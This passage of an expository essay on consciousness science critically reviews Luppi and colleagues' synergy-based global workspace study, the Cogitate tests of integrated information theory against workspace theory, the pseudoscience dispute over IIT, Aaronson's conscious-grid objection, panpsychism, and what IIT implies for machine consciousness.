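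### Gateways and broadcasters

In the 2024 architecture, gateways gather information from specialised parts of the brain, the workspace integrates it, and broadcasters send the result back out. Gathering means combining different pieces of information, so gateways should have synergistic links with many parts of the brain. Broadcasting means giving many parts the same information, so broadcasters should have widespread redundant links. This definition directly addresses Bor and Seth's 2012 complaint that nobody had specified "broadcast" well in neural terms.

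Luppi and colleagues looked for these regions in scans of 100 resting volunteers from the Human Connectome Project, a public collection of brain data. They divided each brain into 454 regions, 400 in the cortex and 54 beneath it, and calculated synergy and redundancy for every pair. They ranked the regions by total synergy and again by total redundancy. The workspace consisted of regions that ranked relatively high for synergy.

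Next they measured how widely each workspace region's links spread across eight modules, which were seven well-known brain networks and a subcortical group:

P = 1 − Σ (share of the region's link strength in each module)²

P is 0 if all the links go to one module, 0.5 if they divide equally between two, and 0.875 if they divide equally among all eight. A region counted as a gateway if it ranked higher for the spread of its synergistic links than for the spread of its redundant ones, and as a broadcaster if it ranked lower.

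Gateways were mainly in the default mode network, which includes the precuneus and medial prefrontal cortex and is active when people remember, imagine or think about themselves. Broadcasters were mainly in the executive control network, especially lateral prefrontal cortex, where Dehaene's theory also places a major broadcaster. A coarser division into 232 regions gave similar results.

The match with Dehaene's theory gives some support to the architecture, but the existence of gateways and broadcasters does not. Only their locations are informative, because the method would find both types in almost any data. When the same regions appear in two rankings, some must be higher in the first and others higher in the second, unless the rankings are identical.

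### Under anaesthesia and after brain injury

In the second part of the study, Luppi and colleagues examined what happens to Φ_R when people lose consciousness. They used scans of 15 volunteers (16, according to their methods section) before, during and after anaesthesia with propofol, and of 22 patients with long-term disorders of consciousness. Φ_R changed significantly in all three comparisons: patients against awake volunteers, anaesthesia against wakefulness beforehand, and anaesthesia against recovery (p < 0.001 for each). It rose in some links and fell in others.

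The team then looked for links that changed in the same direction in all three comparisons. To control false positives, they judged each link by the weakest of its three results. They added up the F-scores of the significant links, which measure how large a difference is relative to chance variation, and counted decreases as negative. The sum was −25.37, so decreases outweighed increases. The decreases affected the precuneus, medial prefrontal cortex and inferior parietal cortex, and all the regions that lost integrated information overall were gateways. Luppi and colleagues conclude that consciousness may fail when the gateways to the workspace break down.

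The team focused on decreases because IIT predicts them. They also found shared increases, mainly among broadcasters in lateral prefrontal cortex, where a workspace theorist would least expect them. These increases may not be real, because no region increased consistently when the team varied the analysis, whereas the decreases in medial prefrontal cortex and the precuneus persisted. One of eLife's reviewers noticed that the map comparing anaesthesia with recovery showed mostly increases and asked whether someone had reversed it. In the final round of review, the team confirmed that the map was correct and that many regions had more integrated information under propofol than after waking. The evidence therefore supports a loss of integration at particular links better than a general collapse.

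With the uncorrected Φ, the only changes common to all three comparisons were increases. The authors treat the success of Φ_R as evidence that their correction works, but this argument is circular if they also use the same decreases to show that consciousness depends on integration.

### How much the measurements can show

The journal rated the findings important and the evidence convincing, but noted that the study relied on a single analytical tool. One reviewer asked what synergy means in "a squishy organ like the brain" and doubted that functional MRI was the right way to study it. The scanner measures blood flow, and each regional signal averages over millions of neurons. The authors replied that they use Φ_R as a large-scale indicator and do not claim that it causes consciousness or is identical to it. This defence is reasonable, but it means they cannot claim to have observed the mechanism.

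Another reviewer questioned how an analysis of pairs could reveal a workspace in which many regions act together. The authors answered that each pair supplies four variables, two past and two future, and that their statistical test treats the affected links as one connected network. Neither point solves the problem. Suppose three units change at random but always preserve whether the number of 1s among them is odd or even. The past of all three gives 1 bit of information about their future, but the past of any two gives none about the future of that pair, so an analysis of pairs would find nothing.

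The same reviewer pointed out that gathering and broadcasting have a direction, but the study's measures of synergy and redundancy are the same in both directions. A redundant link might mean that one region sends information to another, or that both receive it from a third. The authors' example of two units with shared noise shows the problem, since redundancy rises as the noise becomes more correlated. The authors agree that future work should include direction. Until then, "gateway" and "broadcaster" are interpretations of statistical links.

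The volunteers were also scanned at rest, and the default mode network is especially active when people have no task. Luppi and colleagues accept that they may therefore have overestimated its role and underestimated that of the executive control network. Because the volunteers were not perceiving anything in particular, the study cannot show a sight or sound entering the workspace.

The study compares states of wakefulness and responsiveness, which are imperfect guides to experience. The authors cite reports of dreaming in up to 27 per cent of cases under anaesthesia, and they cannot rule out that some of their own volunteers were conscious but disconnected from the outside world. The patient group may also have included minimally conscious people. A change found with both propofol and brain injury is less likely to be a side effect of either, but it could still reflect a loss of alertness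 or thought rather than of experience.

### The problem of calculating synergy

For two sources and one target, mutual information gives three equations, one for each source alone and one for both together, but there are four unknowns. ΦID has 15 equations for 16 unknowns, so researchers must add a formula for redundancy, and they have not agreed on one. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) reviews the competing measures and their properties. According to Mediano and colleagues, some of the properties researchers want are incompatible, so no formula is likely to suit every purpose.

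The choice affects the map of the workspace. Luppi and colleagues give this formula for synergy:

synergy = I(both pasts; both futures) − the larger of I(past of X; both futures) and I(past of Y; both futures)

If two regions never interact and each permanently holds its own random bit, their joint past gives 2 bits about their joint future, and either past alone gives 1 bit. The formula therefore gives 1 bit of synergy, although neither region has combined anything. With continuous signals, a region whose activity changes slowly could likewise appear synergistic just because it predicts its own future well. Φ_R doesn't have this fault. In this example it is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. The anaesthesia results are therefore more reliable than the map of the workspace. But the map has some independent support, since Luppi and colleagues report that another group found a similar synergistic architecture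 using an entropy-based decomposition.

The 2025 paper on ΦID strengthens the case for Φ_R. Across 1,053 datasets from biology, physics, society and computer simulations, two redundancy formulas gave values of Φ_R that correlated at 0.95. The two formulas therefore rank systems similarly, though other formulas might not. This result doesn't test whether Φ_R tracks consciousness. Mediano and colleagues compare choosing a formula to choosing a prior in Bayesian statistics, and recommend checking that results hold under more than one formula.

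Comparing two brains raises another problem, because noise that halves all the information in a system also halves the synergy, even though synergy's share of the total stays the same. *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems* (2024) handles such comparisons with null models, artificial systems that provide a baseline. Luppi and colleagues compared the values of Φ_R directly, so the decreases they found might partly reflect a change in how predictable the signals were overall.

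ΦID also uses only two moments, so it captures everything a system carries forward only if the system has no memory. Brains have memory, so Bor and his co-authors consider Tononi's Φ undefined for brains. Researchers can still calculate Φ_R for a brain, because it is based on observed activity, but it may miss information that takes longer to reappear.

### Has the study reconciled the theories?

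The study gives a clearer account of what a workspace might do, but it doesn't reconcile the theories. IIT implies that a system that integrates information without broadcasting it could be conscious, and workspace theory implies that it could not. Luppi and colleagues put integration and broadcasting in the same architecture and never say which of them would be enough for consciousness. They can do this because the study, like other work in weak IIT, drops the claim that consciousness is integrated information, the main reason the theories conflict.

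Committed supporters of IIT would reject the measure. Φ_R comes from the 2008 version of the theory and describes pairs of regions, and the authors warn that it is not the integrated information of a whole brain. Φ_R is 1 bit when one unit simply copies another, but in current IIT a system with only one-way connections has no integrated information. IIT supporters would also see no need for broadcasters, since they think an experience depends on a system's causal structure and not on whether the experience's contents reach the rest of the brain.

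Defenders of workspace theory could accept most of the architecture and explain the results without IIT, because the workspace has nothing to broadcast if the gateways fail. But they would find no ignition in the results, though a resting scan that takes one image every two seconds is poorly suited to detecting it. They would also ask why lateral prefrontal cortex, the best-known broadcaster in their theory, showed no reliable loss. The same question applies to Bor's earlier work, because the executive control network closely resembles the prefrontal parietal network that he and Seth tied to consciousness in 2012.

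A real synthesis would need its own predictions for cases where integration occurs without broadcasting or broadcasting without integration, much as Cogitate sought predictions that could separate the two theories in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. For example, Φ_R might stay high among the gateways while broadcasting fails. This case would be difficult to interpret because people probably couldn't report an experience at the time without broadcasting it. Researchers would have to rely on what people remembered afterwards, as they do with dreams.

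## The dispute over whether integrated information theory is science

Cogitate is a consortium that tested IIT against global neuronal workspace theory. It included supporters of both theories, among them Tononi and Dehaene, and researchers committed to neither. Before the experiments began, they agreed on the predictions, the design and what would count as failure. The neutral researchers then collected and analysed the data. The first results became public in June 2023, and the full study appeared in Nature in April 2025. Bor was not one of its authors.

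### The Cogitate experiments

Cogitate showed 256 people clear pictures of faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants watched for two rare targets, such as a particular face and a particular object, and could ignore the other two categories. This let the researchers study brain activity evoked by pictures that people saw but had no reason to act on. They scanned 120 participants with functional MRI and recorded the brain's magnetic fields in another 102. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

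The first prediction concerned where the brain holds the contents of experience. Supporters of IIT expect the neurons with the most Φ to lie mainly at the back of the cortex, whereas workspace theorists say prefrontal cortex plays a necessary role. Using recordings from the implanted electrodes, software could tell faces from objects with over 95 per cent accuracy at the back of the brain and about 70 per cent in prefrontal cortex, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It could also tell which way a face was turned from activity at the back, but not from prefrontal activity, except in the magnetic recordings. Accuracy there was 35 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing, and signals may have leaked in from other regions.

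The second prediction was about timing. According to IIT, the relevant activity should last as long as the experience, whereas according to workspace theory there should be a brief ignition when a picture appears and another when it vanishes. At the back of the brain, 25 of 657 electrodes stayed active for as long as the picture was visible. That met the agreed criterion for IIT, although information about a face's orientation faded after half a second, while people could still see the face. Many of the 655 prefrontal electrodes responded when a picture appeared, but in the planned analysis none showed the predicted response both then and when it vanished. Poor sensitivity is an unlikely explanation, because ten electrodes in visual areas did show this response.

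The third prediction concerned communication between brain regions. IIT's supporters expected lasting, high-frequency synchrony between early visual areas and the areas specialised for faces or objects. Workspace theorists expected a short burst of synchrony between those specialised areas and prefrontal cortex. The planned analysis supported neither prediction. An exploratory analysis found prefrontal links at about the time workspace theory predicted, and visual links that were too brief for IIT. But only 12 electrodes were in early visual areas, compared with 472 in prefrontal cortex, so IIT's failure here is less certain than the missing second ignition.

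The results are mixed for the prefrontal parietal network, which Bor and Seth linked to consciousness in 2012. Activity in parts of parietal and frontal cortex distinguished faces from objects even when both were irrelevant to the task, which suggests these regions do more than prepare a response. But although people plainly saw which way the faces were turned, activity in prefrontal cortex contained almost no information about it.

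The consortium declined to give a verdict on either theory. It also conceded that each theory's mathematical core is hard to test directly, and that theorists could respond to a bad result by changing the proposed brain regions and keeping the core. Deriving any of the three predictions from the formula for Φ also requires an assumption about where in the brain Φ is highest or how it should show up in recordings.

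### The letter and the replies

On 16 September 2023, 124 researchers and philosophers published an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. Press coverage of the June results apparently prompted it, according to The Conversation's *Nobody knows how consciousness works*. According to Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023), the signatories mainly objected that IIT implies that inactive grids of logic gates are conscious, possibly more so than humans, and that lab-grown clumps of brain cells and very early foetuses probably are too. They argued that the label should stand until someone can test the theory as a whole, not just "hand-picked auxiliary components" that other theories share. They did not claim that IIT lacks all intellectual merit.

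Liad Mudrik, one of Cogitate's leaders, gave the most direct answer on testability. "Not only did we test it, we managed to falsify one of its predictions," Mudrik told Scientific American for *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*. This shows that IIT's supporters make claims about the brain that can be proved wrong. It doesn't fully answer the letter, because they could give up the failed prediction and keep Φ. But in any science, a single test rarely covers everything a theory implies. The INTREPID consortium's planned test of silent neurons would check a claim that is central to IIT and that its main rivals don't share.

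Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist who did his doctorate with Tononi, had just published a book that discussed IIT's failures. He still defended the theory in *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, and told Scientific American that the complaint about weak tests applied to other theories too. That is a good reason not to single out IIT, but it isn't evidence for the theory.

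The critics set out their case at greater length in March 2025 in a Nature Neuroscience comment, *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, signed collectively as "IIT-Concerned". Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2025) replied in the same journal with *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, whose 22 authors include Hoel. Zimmer (2025), in The New York Times, quotes their judgement that the original letter "had much fervor and little fact".

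They mainly argue that the attack exposes a crisis in computational functionalism, the view that the right kind of information processing is enough for consciousness. IIT challenges that view because it starts from experience rather than from what a system does. Functionalism may well explain some of the hostility, but people who aren't functionalists can also doubt that a grid of logic gates is conscious. A crisis in functionalism also wouldn't make IIT any easier to test.

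In *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) critically examined the charge and tried to draw positive lessons for the field from the dispute.

### Where Bor stands

Bor signed neither the letter nor the 2025 comment. Adrian Owen, who supervised Bor's doctorate, and Tristan Bekinschtein, who worked with Bor at Cambridge, signed both. Bor appears to have made no public statement about the letter, and his opinion of it cannot be inferred from his not signing, since he may never have received it or may have had other reasons.

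Seth took a position in Nautilus in 2023, acknowledging having criticised IIT but citing a survey at the field's main conference in which nearly half of respondents thought the theory definitely or probably promising. Bor and Seth have written together since 2012, but Seth's remarks aren't evidence of Bor's views.

Bor has come closest to taking a position in the April 2026 paper by Barrett and colleagues, which he and Seth both signed. In it, they agree with the critics that Φ has no defined value for a brain, that experiments on brain complexity don't confirm the full theory, and that Cogitate used no measure of integrated information, not even a proxy.

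The first point is arguably more damaging than the letter. If the formula gives no value of Φ for a brain, experiments have no value to contradict. Bor and his co-authors treat this as a fault to repair. A badly defined theory can still be science as long as its supporters acknowledge the fault and try to fix it.

They disagree with the critics about panpsychism and inactive grids, and conclude that there are enough successes to show that "the approach has merit". The disagreement about merit is partly one of emphasis, given what the letter conceded about IIT's intellectual merit. They cite the critics' 2025 comment but don't discuss whether "pseudoscience" is the right word, though they say IIT has inspired "rigorous scientific research and debate", which is hard to reconcile with that label.

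### The conscious grid

The objection about grids goes back to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In 2014, Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, argued that simple machines could have far more Φ than a brain. Aaronson used an earlier version of the measure. For a system divided into parts A and B:

Φ(A, B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

EI(A→B) is the number of bits by which B's next state varies when A's present state is random and B's is fixed. The system's Φ is the value for its weakest division, after a correction for parts of unequal size. Aaronson's example takes a list of n whole numbers, each from 0 to p − 1, and multiplies it by a fixed table of numbers chosen so that any large group of outputs depends heavily on any large group of inputs. There is then no weak place to divide the system, and:

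Φ = (n / 2) × log₂ p

With 1,000 numbers and p at about a million, each number carries about 20 bits and Φ is about 10,000 bits, half the information in the system. Φ grows without limit as the list gets longer. Yet the calculation is only a variant of one that helps disc players correct errors. Aaronson added that networks of simple logic gates would also have a high Φ if wired as "expander graphs", in which every group of gates has links to many others.

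Tononi accepted the conclusion and added that even a flat square grid of gates is conscious, as Aaronson reports in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. A grid of a million gates is 1,000 gates wide, so cutting it in half severs about 1,000 links. Φ therefore grows roughly as the square root of the number of gates. In a single row of gates, a cut severs only one link, so Φ stays tiny however long the row is.

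Tononi argued that science often overturns common sense, and that facts about the brain should decide. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons and the cerebral cortex about 16 billion, but removing the cerebellum hardly affects consciousness. IIT can explain this because the cerebellum's modules have few links with one another. Aaronson answered that nobody has shown that the cerebellum has no separate consciousness. People assume it has none, just as they assume a grid isn't conscious. If the assumption about the cerebellum can count in favour of IIT, the one about the grid should be able to count against it. This reply seems right, and it weakens the appeal to brain evidence whenever that evidence depends on judging from outside which systems are conscious.

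Bor and his co-authors defend IIT differently. They accept that an inactive grid may have an enormous Φ, but they would replace Φ with several measures, and they judge the grid by those. Left alone, an inactive grid stays in the same state. On IIT's account of how space feels, it would experience an empty expanse, with no objects and no sense of time. The grid would therefore have a high average Φ, but no variation in the contents of its experience and very little complexity in their structure. They conclude that the grid is minimally conscious, whatever its size.

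This defence makes the grid's supposed experience less extravagant, but it changes the theory. Tononi defines Φ as the quantity of consciousness, as Bor and his co-authors acknowledge. Pautz (2015) points out in *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?* that a grid with ten times the Φ of a person's brain would then have ten times that person's "amount" of consciousness. The critics are therefore right that, under IIT as it stands, a grid could be more conscious than a human. Bor and his co-authors call this a misunderstanding, but their answer depends on their own proposal to replace Φ with several measures.

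Tononi might also deny that the structure is so simple. He wrote in his reply to Aaronson that the experience of empty space contains "a remarkable amount of structure", because a person looking at a blank screen is aware of countless locations, directions and distances. Bor and his co-authors would call the same experience simple because its structure is so repetitive. Both descriptions are reasonable, much as a page of identical letters can be long but easy to compress. But Bor and his co-authors haven't given a formula for complexity, so they have not yet shown that "minimal" is correct.

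Their argument about change has another difficulty. They write that the grid would have an experience when someone first assembles it and no further experiences while it stays inactive, but they also give it a high average Φ over time. Both claims can be true only if the first experience continues indefinitely. An unchanging experience is still an experience, and they admit that any consciousness in a grid might remain a problem, though a smaller one.

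The defence also covers only part of the original objection. Bor and his co-authors discuss inactive, flat grids, but Aaronson's main examples were active calculations. He suggested feeding each output back in as the next input, which could keep the system's state changing. Neither argument for minimal consciousness clearly applies to such a system, because its contents need not be constant and its wiring is not a simple grid. A defender could still say that the resulting experience would lack the structure of a human one, but nobody has calculated this.

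### Panpsychism and proto-consciousness

Tononi's supporters have long distinguished IIT from panpsychism. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, agree with panpsychists that some very simple systems may be slightly conscious. But they argue that heaps of sand, groups of people and networks whose signals travel in only one direction are not conscious.

Bor and his co-authors accept the word "panpsychism" more readily. On their reading, IIT divides all of space and time into conscious regions that never overlap and leave no gaps. This is compatible with the example of the sand, because a heap can lack an experience of its own while the matter in it belongs to many smaller conscious regions. Most of these regions would have almost no content, and IIT's supporters call them "ontological dust". A rich experience arises only where matter is arranged in a very complex way, as in a brain.

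Bor and his co-authors argue that this picture is no stranger than its rivals, since materialists have to explain how unconscious matter gives rise to consciousness, and no prominent theory explains the basic mechanism. They are right that an implausible metaphysical claim does not make a theory unscientific. But the critics also complained that nobody can test the theory's wider claims, and the dust is a good example. It cannot report anything, and no behaviour depends on whether it has experiences. Bor and his co-authors call the view "perfectly compatible with empirical science", but this means only that no observation contradicts it.

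For readers who dislike the label, they offer a "possible workaround". Theorists could use "proto-consciousness" for most of what "consciousness" now covers in IIT, and keep "consciousness" for structures above some level of complexity, with contents at least minimally comparable to an ordinary waking moment in a healthy adult.

This would make discussion easier but wouldn't remove the problem. If the dust has some faint experience, IIT is still a form of panpsychism under another name. If it has none, some structures with integrated information have no experience, and IIT is wrong to equate the two. Bor and his co-authors don't choose between these options or say where the threshold would be. A threshold based on waking adults would also have to be applied carefully to infants and animals, whose experience may differ from an adult's without being faint.

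### Implications for machines

The 2023 signatories worried that public acceptance of IIT would influence debates about whether AI systems are sentient. The theory suggests that software is not. Tononi and Koch argue that a digital computer would experience "next to nothing" even while faithfully simulating a human brain. On their view, consciousness depends on how a machine's physical parts affect one another, and a program can reproduce a brain's behaviour without reproducing that causal structure. IIT therefore doesn't support inferring from a chatbot's writing that it is conscious.

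The theory does allow for other kinds of conscious machines. A grid of gates that does nothing useful could have more Φ than a computer that behaves like a person. To judge whether a machine is conscious, anyone who accepted strong IIT would have to examine its circuits and disregard its abilities, and they could not finish without a working formula.

Bor and his co-authors describe IIT as a non-computational theory, but give no verdict on any AI system. Their one remark about moral status is that the term "proto-consciousness" might ease fears of granting rights too widely. But a new term couldn't settle what anyone owes to a machine. That would depend partly on whether the machine could suffer, which they list among the things IIT has yet to address.
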